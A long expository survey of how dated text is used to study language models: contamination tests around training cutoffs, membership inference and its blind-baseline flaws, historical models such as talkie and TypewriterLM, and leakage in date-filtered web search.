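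Lee's tests with language models don't rule out other causes either. The share of abstracts using the Korean word for "structural" rose from 2.4% in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, but five models used it in at most 6% of their abstracts when given various writing and editing tasks. Authors may have used other models or prompts, or picked up the word themselves.

Even if human habits stay the same, the projection's statistical error grows the further it extends past the data. For a line fitted to five yearly values from 2018 to 2022, the standard error is about a third larger in 2025 than in 2023, and more than twice the 2023 figure by 2030.

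The marker words also go out of date. In the English abstracts of Korean journals, the share containing at least one of 33 well-known markers such as "delve" and "pivotal" rose from 10% before 2023 to 41% in 2025, then fell to 32% in 2026. A newer set of words kept rising, so the fall doesn't mean that authors stopped using AI. Lee found that newer models use different words. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used a verb meaning "contribute" in 77 of 100 Korean abstracts, while two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in only 5 or 6. Researchers can replace old markers with new ones because an archive of full texts lets them calculate the 2018–2022 trend for any word, but they can't extend the human baseline past 2022.

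### Why wordfreq stopped

At least one project ended because human language became difficult to observe after ChatGPT. Wordfreq is a free software library that gives the frequencies of words in many languages. Its developer, Robyn Speer, says in project notes reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms that the data is a snapshot of language up to about 2021 and that further updates are unlikely.

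Speer gave the reasons in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, a note that circulated in September 2024. In its opening, Speer doubts that anyone has dependable data on how people have used language since 2021. The open web, one of wordfreq's sources, had always contained spam, but Speer could often identify and control it. AI-written text was harder to separate because it looks like ordinary writing, and including it would distort the frequencies.

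Speer also objected to the generative AI industry and did not want to do work that could help it or be mistaken for part of it. Collecting large amounts of text used to be uncontroversial, but people now use the tools for it mostly to train generative AI.

The existing wordfreq data still show roughly how common words were before ChatGPT. They can't replace a dated archive in excess-vocabulary studies, because they give only one frequency for each word and so don't show whether its use was already rising.

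## Can dated text show what a model has already seen?

Dated text can also help to find out what a model learned from, which matters most for test contamination. Hubble is a family of models built to study this. Its developers trained two matching models and inserted test questions into the corpus of only one. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) re-analysed the published results and found that a single copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40.

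Outsiders can't repeat that comparison on a commercial model, because they have neither its training data nor an otherwise identical model trained on uncontaminated data. They can check indirectly by comparing how well the model answers questions written before and after its training data ended. It can't have memorised the newer questions, so if it does much better on the older ones, it may have memorised some of them.

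Capture dates can identify the older questions but not the newer ones, because a text may be much older than its first capture. For the newer ones, researchers use material that is unlikely to have existed earlier, such as reports of recent events or problems from contests with known dates.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

Some of the clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. Zhang and Stadie compared two older models with a group of newer ones whose training data ran into 2025. The newer models could have learned from problems released before and after the older models' cutoffs, so their scores would not be expected to change at those dates. Relative to the newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in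 April 2024. Neither fell significantly at any other date tested. If harder problems had caused the drops, both models' scores would have fallen at the same date, so memorisation is the best explanation.

Finding no drop is harder to interpret. *InteractBench* (2026), another programming test, found no sudden change with release year for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. That could mean the models had not memorised the problems, but the wording of a test's questions can also make a drop disappear.

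*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. The researchers used a language model to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. But when three of the models had to fill in words blanked out of 400 of the papers' abstracts, all three scored lower after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With three other models and an earlier set of papers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points. The wording also mattered on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions.

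Rewriting a question leaves its source in the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's public training corpus, using a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the right paper ranked first among 10,000 sampled documents 77.5% of the time. For questions that a language model had written about the same papers, it ranked first 17.5% of the time. If performance does not drop, it may therefore be because the model had not seen the source, or because seeing it did not help.

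### A drop without any memorisation

A test can also suggest contamination where there is none. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models forecasting questions about events that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs. If those dates are right, none of the models could have learned the outcomes. The researchers split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, as if they were looking for contamination, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half. This is probably because a model's information is more current for the weeks just after its cutoff than for the following year.

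Zhang and Stadie measured performance with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model's average error is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, memory may have lowered the error on the older questions by 0.05. But memory may have contributed nothing, if the model had better information about the earlier period. Or the older questions may have been harder, and memory may have lowered the error on them from 0.25 to 0.15. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish these cases, however many questions there are. Nor can forecasts and outcomes show that memory didn't help a model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff.

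Even a vague memory of an event can improve a model's forecasting score considerably. Suppose a model that hadn't seen the outcome would give an event a 40% chance. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. If half-remembered news reports raise the forecast to 70%, halfway to the truth, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Splitting texts by date can show that a model was not trained on a given text, because a text newer than the model can't have been in its corpus. A higher score on older texts doesn't prove that the model was trained on them, since they may also be easier, be worded differently or depend less on recent information. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) therefore calls date splits "evidence rather than proof".

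Better designs include a comparison. One is to check for a sudden change in performance exactly at the cutoff, since information should go out of date gradually but memorised outcomes stop there. Another is to subtract the change seen in a similar model that could not have learned the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested these ideas by training two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). The text included news-style reports about forecasting questions, which stated the outcomes for only one copy. A single report lowered the informed copy's error by about 0.01, and 64 reports lowered it by 0.063. Its performance dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, while the other copy showed no significant drop. That drop overstated the effect of memory, which had improved the informed copy's forecasts by only 0.024 on average.

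The researchers found one such signal among the leading models they tested for forecasting. GPT-5.5's advantage over two related models, which had made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, fell by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. When the researchers compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with unrelated ones, none of the four showed a significant drop at its own cutoff. These comparisons can't rule out such a signal, because they could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

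### Which date is the cutoff?

All these tests need a date for the end of the training data, but the developer's stated cutoff is often unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information from up to a few months after that date. The model's release date is a safer limit, because most developers don't change a model after releasing it. Even that limit fails if the developer later adds newer information to the model's standing instructions, or if the model can search the web.

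Much of a model's information may also be years older than the announced date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this with old versions of Wikipedia. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely, and found it in four steps:

1. They collected the 5,000 most edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
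2. For each version, they measured how well the model predicted the first 512 tokens.
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. They took the month with the best average prediction as the effective cutoff.

Their measure of prediction was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token,

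perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

Wikipedia suits this method because it records the date of every version, and the same articles recur each month. Every model also gets the same texts, so the texts alone can't explain why the best month differs between models.

| Model | Wikipedia dump in its corpus | Version it predicted best |
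|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | Early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's developers included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in their corpus came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from Common Crawl, whose snapshots contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles. Falcon-RW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but their corpus still contained copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses two versions of an article that differ only slightly. In one corpus, Cheng and colleagues found a pair that differed only in spaces and line breaks. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo match the date of their Wikipedia dump because its text appeared three times in their corpus,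 which outweighed the older copies.

An effective cutoff helps predict which facts a model will get wrong because they have changed, but it is a poor guide to test contamination. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is mid-2019, but its corpus could still contain a test published in 2022.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, extended the Wikipedia method to newer models. Across 13 models, its date was off from the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. They got within 0.85 years with a test of grammar. They gave each model the words "In 2021 there", changing the year each time, and looked for the first year in which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ended in December 2023, the grammar test gave 2022 and the Wikipedia method gave May 2019. The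 comparison is a little unfair to the Wikipedia method, because Cheng and colleagues designed it to date one source and not the whole corpus. The 2019 result may correctly describe the Wikipedia text that Llama learned from.

Asking a model about recent changes doesn't reliably reveal its cutoff either. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. For one group of places, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time when the prompt didn't mention a date. Many models could give the new answer if the question named the reform, so a question that didn't name it would have made them look more out of date than they were.

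### Guessing from word probabilities

Membership inference means using a model's word probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training corpus. The simplest approach is to treat low perplexity, which means the model predicts the text well, as a sign that the text was in the corpus. But a model can also predict simple prose well without having been trained on it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text probably contains a few words with very low probabilities, such as an unexpected name, whereas a model that has learned the text should assign those words higher probabilities.

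Their score, called Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log pᵢ

The sum covers only those tokens, and E is the number of them. The researchers set k to 20, so in a passage of ten tokens, the score uses the two least likely. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.002, the score is −5.41. If they are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is −2.65, and the model is more likely to have seen the passage.

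To test the score, Shi and colleagues needed texts that models had seen and texts they had not, so they built a collection called WikiMIA. It contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events, created before 2017, which they assumed models trained on Wikipedia had seen. It also contains 394 articles about events from 2023 onwards, which models released before then could not have seen.

They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. The researchers also applied Min-K% to 100 copyrighted books and concluded that GPT-3 had probably learned from most of them. They set the threshold for that test by comparing books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with books first published in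 2023.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

In both tests the seen texts were old and the unseen ones were new, so a method could succeed by recognising recent writing, whatever the model had learned. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easy this is by sorting the WikiMIA articles without a language model. They found the latest date mentioned in each article and labelled the article "seen" if that date was before 2023. With false alarms on 5% of the unseen articles, this rule identified 52.3% of the seen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership method. A simple classifier that used all the words in an article identified 94.7%.

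Deleting the dates would not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher removes every date from 100 texts written before 2017 and 100 written since 2023. If 44 of the newer texts mention Covid-19 or ChatGPT and none of the older ones do, a rule that labels any text mentioning either one "unseen" has an AUC of 0.72. That equals Min-K%'s average on WikiMIA, even though the rule uses no information from any model.

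Even one month can make a difference. Das and colleagues found that research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name for submissions to a computer-vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March. They tried eight collections in all, and on each of them a method that never consulted the model did at least slightly better than the best published result. The table shows five:

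| Seen and unseen texts | Measure | Best membership method | Method without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 and from 2023 (WikiMIA) | Caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books memorised by GPT-3 and books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Papers up to February 2023 and from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers from February and from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
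| Project Gutenberg books added before and after February 2019 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The Project Gutenberg result is a warning for anyone who uses library collections. The books were all first published between 1850 and 1910, so their language should have been much the same. But Project Gutenberg had changed the information it puts at the start of each file, for example by linking to pages ending in ".html" instead of ".htm", and the classifier could use such details to tell when a file was added to the collection. Even without these details, it identified 16.6% of the seen books.

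These results show that the collections were bad tests, but not that membership inference never works. A fair test needs seen and unseen texts from the same period. The Pile, a public training corpus from 2020, provides both because its makers set aside part of it for testing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used it to test five methods on the Pythia models. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 with the largest model, barely better than guessing. When the researchers replaced the unseen articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC for the same model rose to 0.719. They could not reproduce the earlier studies' exact conditions, so they left open whether dates alone explained those studies' successes.

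The results were poor partly because models are usually trained on each text in a huge corpus only about once. Unseen text also overlaps with the training data. On average, roughly a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the Pile. The methods did better on models that had gone through the same corpus several times, so they may still detect that a model was trained on a test that many websites have copied.

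Later work with matched texts has been no more encouraging. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared documents that a Pythia model had processed by a given point in training with documents it had not yet reached. Classifiers that used only the words could not tell the two groups apart, so membership methods could not rely on differences in date or topic. No method did significantly better than chance with any of the models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

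Date splits can also make newer methods look better than they are. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced a contamination score called CoDeC and tested it on annual benchmarks. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after the model's cutoff. Contamination would produce this gap, but later editions may also differ in subject and style. When *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested CoDeC on OLMo 2, the score was high for a set of school mathematics problems known to be in the training data and only slightly lower for two tests whose questions were not in it, so the score did not clearly separate them.

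### Reading or remembering?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given text. Forecasters also worry that the training data covered what happened after the text was written. For example, a model asked to judge the economy from a central bank's 2021 statement may rely on memorized information about the rise in inflation in 2022 instead of interpreting the statement. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tried to measure such memorization using 429 documents that the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee published between 2000 and 2026.

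In one test, the models saw no documents. They were given only the name of each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate above or below 2%. The comparison was with small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. A set of these, each trained on text that ended before the growth figure came out, had an AUC of 0.48. But a model whose text ended in 2011 reached 0.64 over all the quarters, and still scored about 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about. It may have associated certain dates or periods with strong growth. An AUC of 0.64 therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the growth figures, although it is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

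Seven modern models had AUCs from 0.66 to 0.83, and six of them scored significantly higher than the set that had no access to the outcomes. This is good evidence that the modern models memorized which years had strong growth. There was too little data to tell whether they memorized individual quarters, or more than a small model trained on text up to 2024 did.

The researchers could not show that this memory improved forecasts. They added models' readings of the documents to a forecast of US growth. Using readings from modern models instead of models that could not know the outcome changed the forecast's error by between −3.4% and +0.9%. With 50 quarters to test on, the researchers could reliably have detected only a reduction of at least about 9% to 13%.

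### Searching the corpus itself

When a training corpus is public, researchers can search it for a text directly. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 with infini-gram, a tool that counts exact phrases in an indexed corpus. The committee often repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, so they searched only for 14-word passages that had not appeared in any earlier document, taking up to three from each document.

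The search found 68% of the documents published up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The latest was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before OLMo 2's announced cutoff. Up to the end of 2022, the search found 183 of 189 statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, so a document dated before the cutoff may well be missing from the corpus.

The researchers also used these counts to check Min-K%. The score separated statements from minutes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But when they compared documents of the same kind from the same year, the AUC for telling those in the corpus from those not found was 0.54, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher without the corpus could easily have mistaken the difference between statements and minutes for evidence of what the model had seen.

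Direct search can also give wrong results. An exact search misses paraphrases, and it can count a document as present when the corpus holds only a news story that quotes it. Looser matching catches edited copies. To trace versions of Wikipedia articles, Cheng and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar documents for each article and measured how many characters would have to change to turn each document into a known version. They accepted a match if the changes were less than 20% of the document's length. This method catches an article with a few new sentences but would miss a thorough rewrite.

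The index must also cover every stage of training. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the text from OLMo 2's first stage. The developers then trained the model on a smaller, selected collection, and after that on examples of how to respond to users. Those examples included the school mathematics problems in the CoDeC test. A search of the first stage alone could miss a test that the developers had deliberately included later.

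## Can an AI system be confined to what was known on a past date?

Tests that compare a model's answers about material from before and after its training cutoff are limited to the cutoff the developer chose, but many researchers would rather choose the date themselves.

Researchers can train a new model only on text from before the date, or tell an ordinary model to ignore what it learned about later events. For recent dates, they can also take a model whose training data ended before the events in question and let it search an archived copy of the web from before the outcome. Old books and archived web pages keep out later information only if their dates are correct.

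### Training only on old text

Luo and colleagues trained their historical language model, TypewriterLM, on about 2.6 passes through a corpus of English texts from 1700 to 1913. They built its token vocabulary from the same texts to keep modern words out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the year US copyright currently begins. A team of economic historians built several versions of Ranke-4B with different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three much smaller Polish models trained for about $104.

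The table gives each model's size in parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | End of 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | End of 1918 |

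Transcription mistakes in old text slow a model's learning. With the same amount of computing, models that Levine and colleagues trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based transcription software made fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old pages, and a model trained on those pages would no longer be confined to what was known at the time.

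After this training, a model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it further on sample conversations, which can introduce modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues took every sample answer from a text published before 1914. A program rejected any answer containing a word not in its source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". The questions were partly modern, since Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 and people then reviewed them.

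Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles after the grading stage. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing talkie* that only the base model is free of help from modern models. A strict test of what someone could have worked out in 1930 should therefore use the base model, although it is harder to put questions to.

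### Tests without memorised answers

A historical model is useful for testing reasoning because it can't have memorised the answers to a modern test, as long as no later text got into its corpus. Levine and colleagues gave a series of such models HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with a few sample programs in Python. Nobody had written a computer program in 1930, so any success had to come from the samples and general reasoning. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to a sample. For example, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

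Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie. It did better than talkie on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two corpora also differ in subject matter and transcription quality, so the remaining gap doesn't show that models learn less from old text.

Changes in language also affect these comparisons, because part of a historical model's low score on a modern test comes from unfamiliar wording. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They kept questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s. The historical model TypewriterLM scored 36.2% on the modern wording and 40.0% on the old. Qwen3-4B, a modern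 model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. A Chinese article, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), gives a different version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the model must derive Einstein's 1905 papers.

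The 1911 version gives the model a good start, because special relativity was six years old by then and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. TypewriterLM's cutoff is slightly too late for this version, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an early form of general relativity in 1913. Language is another obstacle, since Einstein wrote his papers in German, but TypewriterLM's corpus is English and talkie's is mostly English.

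Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models would fail. Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. Choosing the assumptions was the hard part, because there was too little experimental data to infer them from, and Zahavy holds that language models have no mechanism for that step. Since the argument is about how such models work, a single clean success would refute it.

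A failure by today's historical models would be little evidence against the argument, because the models are too weak. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) judges talkie too poor at reasoning to make reliable forecasts, let alone discover new physics, and in September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted it among the largest models of its kind. The limited supply of old text keeps developers from making such models much larger, though Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens. A success would be convincing only if the corpus contained no text from after the cutoff, since one 1920s physics textbook misdated in a catalogue could supply the answer.

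### How later text gets in

Despite its 1930 cutoff, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal laws, two with the wrong dates. It has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents with phrases that were too modern from the corpus, but it missed some. They write that likely sources of such leaks include modern documents with wrong dates and old works to which a later editor added an introduction or footnotes.

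Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources. Most of the model's training text comes from Harvard's Institutional Books collection, where the main date for a book is its year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the journal began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume describing the Czechoslovak republic, declared in 1918, passed the date filter. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, and a much later volume mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The first version of TypewriterLM could describe that law, which was enacted half a century after the model's cutoff.

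Kocur's audit of the Polish corpus shows how hard it is to find text from after the cutoff by its content. He searched for words such as "Gestapo", for web addresses and book numbers, and for later years in phrases that give a date. Many apparent leaks were genuine old text. Stalin was an ordinary surname in the press of 1914, a loan contract from 1908 ran until 1968, and an encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the software had misread 1289. Checking the Internet Archive's records for some of the documents turned up 13 scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue dates had flagged none of these real leaks.

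After training the models, Kocur rechecked one source and found 90 documents that were certainly from after the cutoff, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. They made up 0.04% of the 3.1-billion-word corpus, or roughly 1.2 million words. Counting every work whose author or translator was still alive after 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38%, or roughly 12 million words.

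Later editing can affect far more of a collection. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a historical model of classical Chinese, mentions another project that used texts from before 1424. That project's author eventually found material by eighteenth-century editors in 19% of the documents.

### Few leaks from a model that remembers little

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped descriptions that contained a year, then kept only the events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and describe correctly, which left 1,744. They asked each historical model about each of these events, including when it happened. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information.

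| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict (relaxed) | Later events recalled, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

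TimeCapsuleLLM is the clearest example of the problem. It recalled no events from after its cutoff date under either standard, but it also recalled hardly any from before it, so it would probably have scored zero even if its corpus had contained a lot of modern history.

TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. The model recalled only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff, most of which its corpus presumably covers. If later text in the corpus covered 40 of the later events equally well, the model would recall two or three of them on average, and one or none 28% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a nearly clean corpus from one that covers dozens of later events.

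The test can miss leaks. Talkie scored zero, which ought to mean more for a model that recalls about a third of earlier events, yet it can name who was president in 1936. In an earlier run of the same test, it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, so whether a leak shows up can vary between runs. The strict standard also misses a leak when the model gives the wrong year.

A second test measures how unlikely a description of each event is under the model, in bits per byte of text, instead of asking the model for answers. For TypewriterLM's base version, the average rose from 1.24 for events up to 1913 to 1.60 for later ones, whereas a modern model showed no such rise from decade to decade. Levine and colleagues found a similar increase for talkie, using nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*. These increases are good evidence that most of each corpus predates its cutoff. The test cannot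 rule out leaks about particular events, because a few leaked events would hardly change an average over hundreds of descriptions.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Ordinary models contain far more information about the past than historical ones do. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, recent reasoning models scored over 90% on questions about period knowledge. The GPT-5 models were also better than talkie at writing in the style of a given decade, perhaps because talkie's corpus covers a whole century and its training doesn't teach it to distinguish the decades. An ordinary model would be a convenient substitute for a historical one if it could respond without using information about later events.

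Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this on three older models. The basic instruction told the model to forget everything after a certain date. The researchers then added one or both of two short steps before the answer:

1. In self-recall, the model states in one sentence what its cutoff is.
2. In question-recall, it briefly lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years.

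Some questions asked directly about a change in the world, such as who held an office. Others depended on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model with no information from after 2019 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will open in 2020. If it answers 2021, the answer reflects information about the pandemic. The table shows how often the models answered as if they had no information about later events.

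| Model and type of question | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 68.1% | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, indirect | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.7% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, indirect | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, direct | 80.7% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, indirect | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

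Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success on indirect questions. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads the model to recall and use relevant facts from after the cutoff. The recall steps improved all three models' results on indirect questions, but even the best result in the table leaves about three answers in ten contaminated by later knowledge.

They also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. Llama had to say whether an event had ever occurred, with its supposed cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The basic instruction worked 72.0% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning helped here, raising the rate to 82.2%, and the two recall steps together worked 89.5% of the time. However, the right answer was "no" at every cutoff, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The 89.5% therefore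 doesn't show that Llama could still recall events from before its supposed cutoff.

Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a model's answer that it has no information about an event is weak evidence that such information isn't affecting its output. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. The model normally answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that this was a leak, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit and the model might have guessed the day.

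Prompting can be adequate for a history lesson or a role-play, where an occasional slip does little harm. It is unsuitable for a forecasting test, because a model can respond that it doesn't remember an outcome and still produce forecasts biased towards it.

### Why date-limited search leaks

Forecasters usually look things up, so a realistic test lets the model search the web. In a retrospective test, where researchers already know the outcomes, the search has to exclude everything published after the question opened. Many studies relied on search engines' date filters to do this.

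El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well date filters work in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They ran 10 to 20 Google searches for each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, limiting results to pages from before the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated each page for leaked information. About a third of the pages contained information from after the date limit. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major clue to the outcome, and 41% had at least one that revealed it. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

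The leaks came about in several ways:

- **Updates.** A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, appeared in a search limited to 2021 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Surrounding material.** An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
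- **Silence.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Leakage was higher for older questions, because the pages had had more time to change. For questions from 2021, 46% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To see how much this could distort a test, the researchers gave a model different sets of pages and compared its Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. The comparison covers only 93 questions, all chosen because at least one page revealed the answer, and it leaves out the clean pages that would normally appear alongside the revealing ones. A typical study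 would therefore be distorted less, but the difference is large enough to make a model with no forecasting skill look excellent.

### Searching a frozen copy

A page stored before a question opened has none of these problems, unless replay software mixes in later files. *Bench to the Future*, a series of tests by the company FutureSearch, uses such pages. For the first edition, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) stored tens of thousands of web pages for each question and found that models forecasting from these pages performed about as well as models that used the live web on questions still open at the time.

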